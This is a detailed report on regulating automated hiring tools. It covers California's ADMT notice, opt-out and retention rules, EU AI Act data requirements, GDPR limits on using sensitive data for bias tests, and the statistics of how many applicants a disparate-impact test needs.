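An employer that uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to decide whom to hire must give applicants a Pre-use Notice before or when it collects the information it will process. It can include this in its Notice at Collection. The notice must explain in plain language what the employer uses the tool to decide, what information affects the output, how the employer uses that output, and what rights the applicant has. If an employer plans to run old applications through a new tool to fill a vacancy, it must notify those applicants first. Scoring the same applications only to test the tool would not require a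 Pre-use Notice, because the employer would not be using the scores to make decisions about the applicants.

After the decision, the accountant can ask why the employer used the tool, how the tool processed their information and what part the output played in the result. The employer may leave out trade secrets, whereas under the GDPR an authority or court would decide how much the applicant may see. California lets employers add statistics on how many people received each output, but doesn't require this. These statistics could help applicants understand their own score, but would help identify discrimination only if the employer also broke them down by group.

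The employer must also let people opt out, and it must use another method to assess those who do. It can't require them to create an account or verify their identity to opt out, and it must stop using the tool on their information within 15 business days.

Most employers will probably try to use one of two exceptions instead. The first applies if applicants can appeal to a person who has the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the tool's output and must consider what the applicant submits. But the employer has up to 45 days to respond to an appeal, or 90 if it explains the delay, and someone else may have the job by then.

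The second exception is specific to hiring and has two conditions. The employer must use the tool solely to assess the person's ability to perform at work. The tool must also work for the employer's purpose and "not unlawfully discriminate based upon protected characteristics". An employer that meets both conditions must still give notice and answer access requests.

The regulations define performance at work as the performance of job duties and exclude an interest in other jobs. A model that scores applicants by how soon they are likely to leave would therefore probably not meet the first condition.

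### What would prove that a tool works and does not discriminate

The regulations don't set a minimum number of applicants for a test or a maximum difference between groups, so an employer that relies on the hiring exception has to decide for itself what evidence would satisfy CalPrivacy.

To show that the tool works, the insurer would compare applicants' scores with their later performance. If it hires four accountants from the 119 applicants the model advanced, a year later it will have performance ratings for only those four, and it can't tell whether the rejected applicants would have done worse. Results from other employers would add more people, but they would be weak evidence if those employers used the tool to hire sales staff or wanted different qualities in an accountant.

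To look for discrimination, the insurer needs to know each applicant's result and group. With only 20 minority applicants, it can't tell from its own figures whether there is ethnic discrimination. California also protects characteristics such as disability, religion and sexual orientation, and the insurer may have no data on these.

A low ratio wouldn't automatically disqualify the insurer from the exception, because the condition concerns unlawful discrimination. An employer can sometimes justify a selection method that disadvantages a group if the method is job-related and necessary for the business. To do so, the employer needs evidence that the method predicts performance, so a vendor that can't show its tool works may also be unable to defend unequal results.

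The insurer needs this evidence before it first uses the tool to reject anyone. It will have no results of its own at that point, so in practice it will depend on the vendor's tests with other employers' applicants. An employer that isn't satisfied with those tests can offer an opt-out or a human appeal instead. But an opt-out might make later tests less reliable, because if people with disabilities opt out more often than others, the remaining records will include too few of them.

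### What the agency removed from its draft

The final rules are much narrower than the November 2024 draft by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). The draft covered technology that substantially facilitates human decisions as well as technology that replaces them, so it could have applied to a CV score that strongly influenced a recruiter. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency wanted to focus on higher-risk uses, make the rules simpler to implement and bring them closer to other jurisdictions' laws. The agency may revisit the definition of covered technology later.

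Several other deletions affect hiring data. The draft also applied its notice and opt-out rules to model training, which would have given applicants a direct way to keep their CVs out of a model. The final version removed this. The agency also dropped a special notice for people who receive an adverse decision, so a rejected applicant will have to remember the Pre-use Notice to know that they can ask for an explanation.

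The CPPA also removed requirements about the quality of personal information from the risk assessment, though a business must still record the minimum information it needs. The EU AI Act, by contrast, will require representative data for hiring tools. California businesses also no longer have to identify certain evaluations of ADMT in their risk assessments, although they may list measures against discrimination as a safeguard. An employer could therefore complete its assessment without examining whether the training data included enough people from small groups. It would discover the gap only if it had to prove that it qualified for the hiring exception.

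Businesses had opposed the wider draft. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that it conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. After the agency narrowed it, some still complained that the definition could cover "decades-old" business tools, including hiring platforms (CPPA, *FSOR Appendix B*). The definition does cover a platform that rejects people automatically, but a technology's age has little bearing on how it affects applicants. Employers can also avoid most of the rules by having someone properly review the applications.

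The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit that campaigns for civil rights in technology, calls the definition an "easily-exploitable loophole" in its *Preliminary Comment* (2026) because employers can appoint staff who are able to override the software but never do. CDT wants the rules to cover tools that assist in employment decisions.

The regulations require the reviewer to analyse the output and other relevant information as well as have the power to change the result, so CDT's description isn't quite accurate, and a recruiter who never looks at the output doesn't meet the requirement. But CalPrivacy would need to find out what recruiters did, and an employer that believes its tool falls outside the rules won't send applicants a notice that might prompt a complaint. Some UK employers wrongly thought their software only supported human decisions, which suggests that employers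 could often make this mistake without intending to evade the law.

### Four-year retention and deletion requests

Separate California rules require employers to keep some data rather than delete it. The state's Civil Rights Council amended its employment discrimination regulations, effective 1 October 2025, to address automated decision systems. The regulations define these systems to include software that only assists a human decision, so they cover many tools that are not ADMT under the CCPA.

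Employers must keep applications and other employment records for four years, up from two. The rule covers data that went into or came out of an automated system, and data used to customise the system for a particular employer. The four years run from the creation of the record or the employment decision, whichever is later. If someone files a discrimination complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case ends.

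Suppose that three months after being rejected, the accountant asks the insurer to delete their application. The CCPA lets the insurer refuse to delete records that other laws require it to keep. The insurer must explain the refusal, delete everything else and use the remaining records only to meet those legal requirements. It must also tell its vendor to follow the same limits on keeping and using the data. The accountant's CV would stay on file for almost four more years, but the vendor could not train a model on it.

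The law is less clear on bias testing. The insurer could argue that checking for discrimination serves the same purpose as the duty to keep the records. The accountant could reply that the duty is to preserve evidence, not to run new tests. The insurer can avoid this dispute if it has already calculated the group totals.

The four-year rule makes testing easier when applicants don't ask for deletion. If the insurer fills a similar vacancy each year and receives 20 minority applications each time, it will have 80 on file after four years, whereas a German employer would usually have only one year's. The Council's regulations also require employers to keep data on applicants' race, sex and national origin, so the files may already include some of the group labels that a test needs. The insurer would still have to show under the CCPA that reusing this data was necessary and proportionate.

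The Council's rules give employers a reason to run such tests, because evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant in a discrimination case. A court or agency can consider the tests' quality, scope, date and results, and how the employer responded to them. A good test doesn't guarantee a successful defence, and an applicant could use a bad result that the employer ignored to support their case.

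### Tractor Supply and enforcement

CalPrivacy's main case involving job applicants so far concerns notices. In September 2025 the agency announced a $1.35 million penalty against the farm and garden retailer Tractor Supply. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the company had not updated its consumer privacy policy for four years. Its notices to job applicants did not describe their CCPA rights or explain how to use them.

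The penalty, the agency's largest at the time, shows that CalPrivacy will enforce the CCPA on behalf of people who have only applied for a job. It covered failings towards customers as well as applicants, so it doesn't show how large the fine would be for a defective applicant notice alone. The case did not concern a hiring algorithm.

According to Fox Rothschild, California's attorney general wrote to large employers in the state in July 2023 to ask how they were complying with the law for employees and applicants. Most of the later penalties in California concerned consumers' rights. There have been no cases under the ADMT rules yet because employers don't have to comply until January 2027.

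### The 2026 consultation on employee data

In April 2026, CalPrivacy's *Invitation for Preliminary Comments* (2026) asked workers and applicants whether they had received privacy notices and whether they had tried to use their rights. It asked businesses what made compliance difficult and whether they audited their service providers.

Business groups asked the agency not to write new rules. According to Bloomberg Law's *Top Tech Firms Oppose California Employee Data Privacy Rules* (2026), TechNet, whose members include Apple and Google, argued that companies were still catching up with the last set. The Business Software Alliance said that an "enormous" amount of employee data was already subject to access and deletion requests, from door-entry logs to records of internal investigations. A banking group warned that letting employees opt out of data collection could be hard.

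Some of these objections are stronger for employees than for applicants. An investigation file may contain other people's confidential statements, and an employer can't run payroll if staff opt out. A rejected applicant's record is usually much smaller, and the employer has less need for it after the vacancy closes.

CDT argued for more detailed notices. Because the regulations treat collecting "employment-related information" as a business purpose, an employer could disclose little more than that. CDT wanted employers to list the types of information they collect and explain how they use each one. It also feared that the exceptions to the right to limit the use of sensitive information, including the one for improving a service, leave workers with little control. An employer might need the service-improvement exception, among others, to test for bias, so narrowing it without providing for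 such tests could make discrimination harder to detect.

*Preliminary Comment*, by Robert Mather, founder of the employment verification company MyEmployment, describes how payroll companies pass employees' records to databases that sell income and employment checks. The largest, Equifax's The Work Number, held 813 million records at the end of 2025, of which only 209 million were active. Equifax has admitted in court that it pays some data suppliers a share of its revenue. Mather has met business leaders who didn't know that their payroll contracts allowed this, and he wants notices to name the database and disclose such payments. His company works in the same market, so he has an interest in stricter rules for Equifax, but the record counts come from Equifax's annual reporting. The insurer could face a similar problem if its hiring vendor's standard contract allowed uses of data that nobody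 at the insurer had noticed.

In another *Preliminary Comment*, an anonymous records manager in financial services reported that colleagues resisted deleting data because there was "always" a business need for it, and that AI was strengthening this argument. The manager added that analysts resisted deidentification because it affected their results. This is one person's account and concerns a company's data in general, but it shows how a company can promise limited retention in its privacy policy and still keep the files.

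Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, doubted that better notices would solve the problem. In his *Preliminary Comment*, he calls the reliance on notice and individual choice an "abysmal failure" and proposes duties that would bind companies regardless of what people had agreed to, such as a duty not to frustrate people's reasonable expectations. His criticism fits recruitment well, because an applicant who objects to the insurer's notice can protect their CV by not applying, but then loses the chance of the job.

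CalPrivacy had listed no proposed rules on its employee-data page by July 2026. It must hold a formal comment period before adopting any.

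## How many applicants a test for bias needs

The EU AI Act, like California's regulations, sets no minimum number of applicants for a bias test. Its Article 10 requires the vendor of a hiring tool to train, validate and test it on relevant and "sufficiently representative" data.

The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation published that July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A tool already on the market by then is exempt until the vendor significantly changes its design. Hiring vendors update their models often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend on whether routine retraining counts as such a change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) cites the slow progress of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

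### What "sufficiently representative" means

The current text of Article 10(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires data to suit the tool's intended purpose and have appropriate statistical properties for the groups the tool will assess. Article 10(4) requires the data to reflect the tool's particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. Under Article 10(2), the vendor must assess whether it has enough suitable data, look for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and identify any gaps in the data. Recital 67, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, extends the standard to labels, such as the ratings a model learns to predict.

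A dataset can match the applicants exactly and still be too small to test for bias. Of the insurer's 400 applications, for example, only 20 come from the ethnic minority. Because Article 10 refers to both groups and quantity, it probably requires enough people from each group to detect a bias. It also lets a vendor meet the standard with a combination of datasets, such as one that mirrors the applicants to measure accuracy and another with extra minority applicants to test for bias.

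*It's complicated* (2025), an analysis of the Act's non-discrimination rules, points out that the Act doesn't define "bias". It also interprets the duty in Article 10(2)(f) to look for bias as covering only the input data. On that reading, a vendor could examine its data properly and still sell a tool with a low impact ratio, although discrimination law might then apply.

Two European standards are meant to supply the detail: one on managing bias (prEN 18283) and one on datasets (prEN 18284), which will define metrics for representativeness (ETUC, *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2026). In June 2025, Davenport, the convenor of the group drafting them, was still asking for help with the section on measures of bias (*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, 2025). A draft of the bias standard came out in November 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial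 Intelligence* (2026). The published summaries of the two standards mention no minimum sample size. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the duties is to follow. For now, vendors have to work out sample sizes themselves.

### How precise an impact ratio is

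The insurer's impact ratio of 0.83 is only an estimate, because the same tool would probably have produced a different ratio for a different group of 20 minority applicants. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true ratios that are reasonably compatible with the result.

Let n₁ and p₁ be the number of applicants and the selection rate in the larger group, and let n₂ and p₂ be the same figures for the smaller group. The impact ratio is p₂ ÷ p₁. It can't fall below 0 but can rise well above 1, so its errors are lopsided. Statisticians usually work with its logarithm, whose errors are more symmetrical.

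The variance of a selection rate p among n applicants is p(1 − p)/n. A small change in p changes its logarithm by 1/p times as much, so the variance of the logarithm is roughly p(1 − p)/n divided by p², or (1 − p)/(np). The two groups contain different people, so their variances add up:

standard error of the log impact ratio = √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

Suppose a large employer's tool advances 20% of 4,000 majority applicants and 15% of 400 minority applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. The majority contributes 0.80/800 = 0.001 to the variance of the ratio's logarithm, and the minority contributes 0.85/60 = 0.0142. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.123. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.241, and e to the power of 0.241 is 1.27. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.75 ÷ 1.27 = 0.59 to 0.75 × 1.27 = 0.95.

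| Majority applicants | Minority applicants | Minority applicants advanced | 95% interval around 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.47 to 1.20 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 60 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 0.66 to 0.85 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 30 | 0.53 to 1.06 |

With 100 minority applicants, the tool might be advancing them at anywhere from less than half the majority's rate to more than the majority's rate. With 400, the interval excludes 1, which is good evidence that the selection rates differ. But the interval still includes 0.8, even with 2,000 minority applicants, so the employer can't be sure that the true ratio fails the four-fifths rule. If the majority stayed ten times as large as the minority, it would take about 5,600 minority and 56,000 majority applicants to bring the upper limit below 0.8.

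The last row shows the 400 case with half of each group missing because of deleted records or unanswered diversity surveys. The interval now includes 1, so there is no longer evidence of a difference, even though the tool treats people the same way as before.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the minority records. If the employer deleted half of the 4,000 majority records but kept all 400 minority records, the interval would be 0.58 to 0.96, which is hardly different. A vendor that wants to hold less data should therefore delete majority records first.

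The formula is less reliable for very small groups. For the insurer's 20 minority applicants, it gives an interval of 0.38 to 1.81, but these limits are rough because the tool advanced only five of them. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives an interval for the ratio itself, without logarithms. For the case with 400 minority applicants, that method gives about 0.57 to 0.93. The second decimal place can vary with the method, so it deserves little weight.

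### Finding bias and ruling it out

The table assumes that each sample shows exactly the true ratio. But a tool with a true ratio of 0.75 might show 0.85 in one sample and 0.65 in the next, so a test can miss a real difference by chance. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for the number of people needed to make this unlikely. With 4,000 majority applicants and selection rates of 20% and 15%, an employer needs about 460 minority applicants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and with only 100 the chance is below 30%.

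A small test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that a tool is fair. Vendors also have an incentive to test on few minority applicants, because they will then seldom find a problem they have to fix.

Singh and colleagues suggest that companies testing their own models might reverse the burden of proof and assume a model is unfair until the data show otherwise. For example, an employer could require the lower limit of the interval to be above 0.8. Suppose there are 4,000 majority applicants and a tool advances exactly 20% of each group. With 100 minority applicants, the lower limit is 0.67. The employer would need about 335 minority applicants to pass. This stricter test suits California's hiring exception, which requires the employer to be able to show that its tool does not unlawfully discriminate.

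### Groups within groups

A tool may treat minority men and majority women fairly but still mark down minority women, for instance by penalising applicants who have both a career break and a foreign qualification. To detect this bias, a tester has to examine intersectional groups, which combine two or more characteristics.

If half of the 400 minority applicants are women, there are 200 minority women to compare with 2,000 majority men. At the same selection rates, the interval is again 0.53 to 1.06. Splitting both groups equally into three age bands leaves about 67 minority women in each band, and the tool advances 10 of them. The interval for one band is 0.42 to 1.35.

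Comparing more groups also produces more false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a tester who makes 20 comparisons on a fair tool should expect one to look significant by chance. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes real bias in small groups even harder to detect.

Some groups are too small for a test to show bias, however badly the tool treats them. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated that if a system rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members for the result to be statistically significant, even if all of them are rejected. The insurer's tool rejects about 70%, so its 20 minority applicants are just enough for a test, but the result would be significant only if the tool advanced no more than one of them, an impact ratio of about 0.17.

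Ferrara and colleagues propose a Bayesian test for cases where either group has fewer than 30 people selected or fewer than 30 rejected. The test starts from an assumption about the likely selection rates, updates it with the data, and simulates many possible values of the true difference between the groups. This gives more trustworthy intervals for small groups than the usual formulas. It can make up for having too few applicants only if the tester adds outside knowledge, such as earlier results, and the answer then depends partly on that choice.

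### Getting more from fewer records

Stratified sampling draws a chosen number of people from each group instead of taking applicants in the proportions in which they apply. According to Singh and colleagues, it is most efficient to sample each group in proportion to how much its results vary. If the selection rate is 20% for the majority and 15% for the minority, that means sampling slightly more majority than minority applicants.

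| Sampling method | Majority | Minority | Total for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten majority applicants for each minority applicant | 4,500 | 450 | About 4,950 |
| Most efficient split | 950 | 850 | About 1,800 |

Stratified sampling cuts the total number of applicants a bias test needs by nearly two-thirds, which fits well with data minimisation. But it almost doubles the number of minority applicants needed, so it doesn't help a vendor that is already short of them.

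Cross-validation can help test for bias in small groups if the vendor trains its own model. If the vendor sets aside a fifth of the 4,400 applications in the main example for testing, the test set contains only 80 minority applicants, and the interval is 0.44 to 1.29. With five-fold cross-validation, the vendor can test on all 400 minority applicants and narrow the interval to roughly 0.59 to 0.95. However, the scores come from five slightly different models, none of which is exactly the one the vendor will sell. A vendor that bought a finished model doesn't need cross-validation if the model wasn't trained on these applications, because it can already test on all 400.

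Comparing scores instead of pass rates uses more of the information in each record, because a score shows how close the applicant came to the cut-off. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, about 220 minority applicants would be enough to detect the same difference, instead of 460. But comparing average scores can miss differences near the cut-off, because two groups with the same average can have different selection rates if one group's scores are more spread out.

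An employer can also combine results from several years, but only while the tool stays the same, because results from an old version are weak evidence of how a new one works.

### Outcomes only for people who were hired

A tester can calculate an impact ratio from just the tool's results and each person's group. To check whether the tool overlooks good minority applicants more often than good majority applicants, the tester also needs to know who would have done the job well. Even with that information, this second test takes more data. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues found that comparing how often a model recognised the people it should select took about 1.6 times as many records as comparing selection rates.

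Most applicants are never hired, so the employer never learns how well they would have done the job. The tool in the main example advances 800 majority and 60 minority applicants. If the employer hires one in ten from each group, it will later have performance ratings for 80 majority employees and 6 minority employees. If five of those six do well, the 95% confidence interval for the minority success rate runs from about 36% to almost 100%.

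Hiring more people would narrow the interval but would not make the sample representative. If the tool marks down minority applicants so heavily that only exceptional ones get through, those the employer hires will probably do very well, so the tool will look accurate for the minority. The good applicants it rejected won't appear in the figures.

The employer could ask recruiters to assess a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the tool's scores. This would reveal some of the tool's mistakes, but the recruiters' assessments are opinions, not measures of performance at work, and recruiters can share the tool's biases. Fabris and colleagues found that research datasets also use substitutes for job performance, including callbacks, job offers and ratings by paid online workers who watched video clips. They warn against treating these substitutes as the truth about who is suitable.

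### Borrowing other employers' applicants

Pooling applicant data across companies solves the problem of small samples. If 50 insurers each contribute 20 minority and 380 majority applicants, with the same selection rates as the original insurer, the interval narrows from 0.38–1.81 to 0.75–0.93.

But another employer's applicants may have different qualifications, apply for different jobs or face a different cut-off. Article 10(4) requires vendors to take such differences into account, and ignoring them can produce a false result. Suppose one employer advances 40% of applicants from each group and another advances 10%. Half of the majority applicants apply to the first employer, but only a fifth of the minority applicants do. The pooled selection rates are 25% and 16%, so the impact ratio is 0.64, even though each employer advances both groups at the same rate. Pooling can also hide bias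 at one employer if the results at the others are good.

A vendor can avoid the false alarm by calculating a ratio for each employer and averaging the ratios, with more weight for the more precise ones. It should still check each employer's ratio for signs of bias, though with 20 minority applicants per employer these ratios will be very noisy.

Pooling CVs also makes the vendor a controller, which adds to its legal duties. But the vendor may not need the CVs to calculate an impact ratio. Each employer could run the tool on its own applications and send the vendor just four numbers: how many people from each of two groups applied, and how many from each the tool advanced. Recital 69 of the AI Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), similarly supports technology that brings algorithms to the data without copying the data.

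The employers would still be processing personal data, including ethnicity, so each would need a legal ground. Small totals can also reveal individual results. If an employer had one minority applicant and reports that the tool advanced none, anyone who knows who applied can work out that person's result. Totals can show that a tool disadvantages a group without showing why, so a vendor that wants to fix the problem may need to see some of the applications.

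### Datasets used in research

A vendor might hope to avoid these problems by testing on an existing research dataset. Fabris and colleagues catalogued 20 that researchers have used to study fairness in hiring, not all of them available to outsiders. These are some of the main ones:

| Dataset | Size | Country | Group labels | Real applicants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPG Resumes | Just under 1 million CVs | Netherlands | Gender, guessed from first names | Real job seekers |
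| IT Resumes | About 900,000 CVs | US | Gender, self-reported | Yes, at eight IT firms |
| Resume Search Engines | 855,000 candidates | US | Gender | Real job seekers |
| ChaLearn First Impression | 10,000 video clips | Unknown | Gender and ethnicity, added by researchers | No, people on YouTube |
| SHL Interviews | 810 people | US, UK, India and Europe | Gender, age, race, country | Real job seekers |
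| Student Interviews | 733 people | Not stated | Gender, self-reported | No, students in mock interviews |
| CVs from Singapore | 135 CVs | Singapore | Ethnicity, guessed from education and early jobs | Yes |

The three largest datasets cover real job seekers but have no ethnicity labels. IT Resumes could give a very precise impact ratio for women, but only for women applying to American IT firms. The Singapore dataset records ethnicity, but its 135 CVs are split among three ethnic groups, an average of 45 each. Its labels are also doubtful, because the researchers classified people who had completed their education in China as ethnically Chinese.

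Only six of the 20 datasets include race or ethnicity, and none includes disability, religion or sexual orientation. Of the 20, six come from the US and three from the Netherlands. Nearly all the datasets concern the early stages of hiring, and none covers the final selection of candidates. Several are synthetic, and the one of Walmart employees has real performance ratings but an artificial group label.

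These datasets let researchers compare methods on the same records. They can't show that a particular tool treats a German insurer's applicants fairly, because none of the 20 is listed as German and few involve accountants.

Newer research has the same gap. The 2025 study of roughly 10,000 real candidate-job pairs included self-reported gender and ethnicity, which most of the older datasets lack, but the candidates had not applied to this insurer. The German CVs in the 2026 anonymisation study are closer to the insurer's setting, but language models wrote them, so there were no real applicants or hiring decisions to examine.

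## Using ethnicity, health and other sensitive data to test for bias

Even with thousands of applications, a vendor can't calculate an impact ratio for an ethnic minority if it doesn't know which applicants belong to that minority. Finding out requires processing data on their ethnicity, which Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies.

One aim of the prohibition is to prevent discrimination. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes this as preventive protection, because an employer that never learns an applicant's religion can't reject them for it. This works better against a prejudiced recruiter than against a scoring model, which can put a minority at a disadvantage without receiving anyone's ethnicity. The prohibition then makes it harder for the vendor to notice the disadvantage.

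### Which characteristics Article 9 covers

EU equality law protects six characteristics at work: sex, age, disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. All except sex and age are also special categories of data under the GDPR (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*). Disability is included because it counts as health data.

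A single audit can therefore fall under two sets of rules. To compare how often its tool advances men and women, the insurer's vendor needs a legal ground under Article 6 and a compatible purpose. To compare the ethnic majority with the minority, it also needs an exception from Article 9. It needs the same exception to compare minority women with majority men, because both group labels include ethnicity. A vendor that runs only the tests that don't require an Article 9 exception will check for sex and age bias but not for bias on the other four characteristics.

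### The exceptions in the GDPR

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider an employer that wants to check whether its software wrongly rejects applicants of a certain ethnicity. After reviewing the exceptions, they conclude that the GDPR prevents such checks in most circumstances, although some equality lawyers had suggested that it does not.

Relying on explicit consent is as doubtful for a bias test as for training. Even if an employer waits until it has filled the job, asking people about their religion or sexual orientation may be awkward, and if too many refuse to answer, the sample is no longer representative. If rejected minority applicants refuse more often than successful ones, the minority's selection rate will look higher than it is.

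The employment exception, Article 9(2)(b), covers processing that is necessary for obligations or rights under employment and social security law. It applies only if EU law, national law or a collective agreement authorises the processing. Dutch law, for example, lets employers use health data when necessary to bring a sick employee back to work. The duty not to discriminate is also an obligation under employment law, but it doesn't authorise anyone to collect ethnicity data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no law in the EU that authorised this for testing AI. A collective agreement might give an employer that authorisation, but a court could still examine whether the processing was necessary, as the German Workday case showed.

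Article 9(2)(f) allows processing that is necessary for legal claims. If a rejected applicant sues an insurer, the insurer could use ethnicity data to defend itself. The exception requires a concrete claim, so it doesn't cover a routine test meant to prevent future lawsuits.

The exception for research and statistics, Article 9(2)(j), looks more promising, since an impact ratio is a statistic. But it too depends on a separate EU or national law. In Germany, section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act permits the use of sensitive data for statistics without consent if the controller's interests considerably outweigh the person's. A German vendor could argue that a bias test meets this standard. The argument would be weaker if the vendor then used the same records to adjust its model, because that goes beyond producing statistics.

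The remaining exception is substantial public interest, under Article 9(2)(g). It also requires a basis in law, and that law must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain specific safeguards. The UK and the EU have both used this exception to permit bias tests.

### The UK's equality-monitoring condition

In the UK, paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 allows an organisation to process data on ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation if this is necessary for "identifying or keeping under review" equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. The aim must be to promote or maintain that equality. The condition doesn't mention AI, but comparing how often a hiring tool advances applicants from each ethnic group fits its wording well.

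The paragraph has three limits. The organisation may not use the data for decisions about a particular person, so it can't raise an applicant's score because of their ethnicity. The processing must not be likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. And people can tell the organisation in writing to stop using their data, and it must stop within a reasonable time. The organisation also needs a policy document that explains how it complies with the data protection principles and how long it keeps the data.

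An employer that meets the condition must still comply with the rest of the UK GDPR. The ICO doubted that purpose limitation would allow employers to reuse answers from ordinary equality monitoring to test AI. A British insurer should therefore state on its monitoring form that it will also use the answers to check its recruitment software for bias.

### Whether the GDPR needed a new exception

The Dutch government considered a national exception for AI tests in 2020. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found similar exceptions in the UK and at least six other places outside the EU: Bahrain, Curaçao, Ghana, Jersey, Sint Maarten and South Africa. They also asked whether the EU should have one.

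The main argument for an exception is that an organisation could use its applicants' ethnicity to find out whether its software discriminates, and then repair it or stop using it. Regulators could also check the software more easily, as could outside researchers if the organisation shared its data with them. Another argument is that people might trust an organisation more if they knew it tested its AI, but the two researchers don't find this convincing.

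They raise several objections to this. Just storing sensitive data interferes with privacy, as both the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights have recognised, and many people dislike it even if nobody looks at the data. Thieves or unauthorised staff may gain access to the data. The organisation may find other uses for them, such as marketing based on sexual orientation, and the police may demand them. Some companies might use bias testing as an excuse to collect sensitive data on a large scale. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* adds that storage can itself lead to stigmatisation and discrimination.

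The last objection is that methods for making AI non-discriminatory are immature, so an organisation might collect the data and still fail to fix the problem. This is a weaker objection to testing than to correction, because an employer that can't repair a biased tool can still stop using it. The risks of theft and misuse are harder to dismiss, because they fall on the minorities the test is supposed to protect, who also have to supply most of the useful data. But these risks are better reasons for strict conditions than for a complete ban.

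In *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius recall that their opinion on whether to allow the use of sensitive data to test for bias kept changing while they wrote, with one phoning the other after a night's sleep to say that the risks were too high after all. They concluded that the decision was political. They also discussed ways to reduce the risks, such as having a national statistics office hold the data, or letting companies run tests under a data protection authority's supervision.

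The EU made that decision in 2024 with Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which allowed providers (the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market) to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. Later writers disagreed about how far this settled the matter. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) considers it reasonable to assume that a company complies if it meets the Act's six conditions and its other duties under the GDPR. In its recruitment example, collecting sensitive data to correct a bias and then using them for something else would still be illegal. *It's complicated* points out that Article 10(5) gives providers a right, which critics of the Act's burdens tend to overlook.

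*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) is less optimistic, citing continuing uncertainty about how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together as a reason to develop tests that need no group labels. These look for clusters of people whom a system treats unusually. In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, Van Bekkum (2024) accepts that a test without sensitive data can give a first impression, but to find an effect on a particular ethnic group, the tester still has to know who belongs to it.

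Van Bekkum welcomed Article 10(5) but identified two gaps. The article applied only to providers, so an employer that rented a hiring tool couldn't use it. It also covered only bias in the data used to develop a system, not bias from the algorithm's design or from how an employer uses it.

### Article 4a of the AI Act

Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026 but never took effect, because six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader Article 4a.

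Article 4a(1) covers providers of high-risk systems, such as the insurer's vendor, and repeats the old rule almost word for word. Article 4a(2) extends the rule to providers of other AI systems and models and to all deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. The insurer itself can now rely on the exception. According to Recital 9, deployers can cause bias too. For example, an insurer might set a much higher cut-off score than the vendor intended and create a gap between ethnic groups that did not appear in the vendor's test.

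Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data but does not require anyone to test for bias. Paragraph 2 states this expressly for the organisations it covers. From 2 December 2027, however, Article 10(2) of the AI Act will require the insurer's vendor to look for bias in its data. The vendor can already use Article 4a to prepare.

In November 2025, the Commission had proposed a looser test that would have let the newly covered organisations process sensitive data to the extent "necessary", according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded with a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. Pingen reports in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* that the wider exception was one of their central concerns. They supported extending the exception,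 but only where the processing was strictly necessary and the risk of harm from bias was sufficiently serious, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

Under the final text, everyone's use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary. The text omits the words "sufficiently serious". For deployers, the test is instead whether a possible bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The difference hardly matters for hiring tools, because ethnic bias in hiring decisions would meet either test.

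According to van Bekkum, the Court of Justice interprets "strictly necessary" demandingly. The controller must choose the least intrusive method that works and define its purpose precisely. A vendor would have to go beyond an aim like "making our tool fair" and state which bias it is looking for, how it will measure that bias and why it needs each person's data.

### Testing a CV screener for ethnic bias

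Suppose the insurer's vendor wants to know whether its CV screener advances minority applicants less often than others. The vendor has to meet all six conditions in Article 4a(1).

| Condition | What the vendor might do |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Explain which substitutes it considered and what they would miss |
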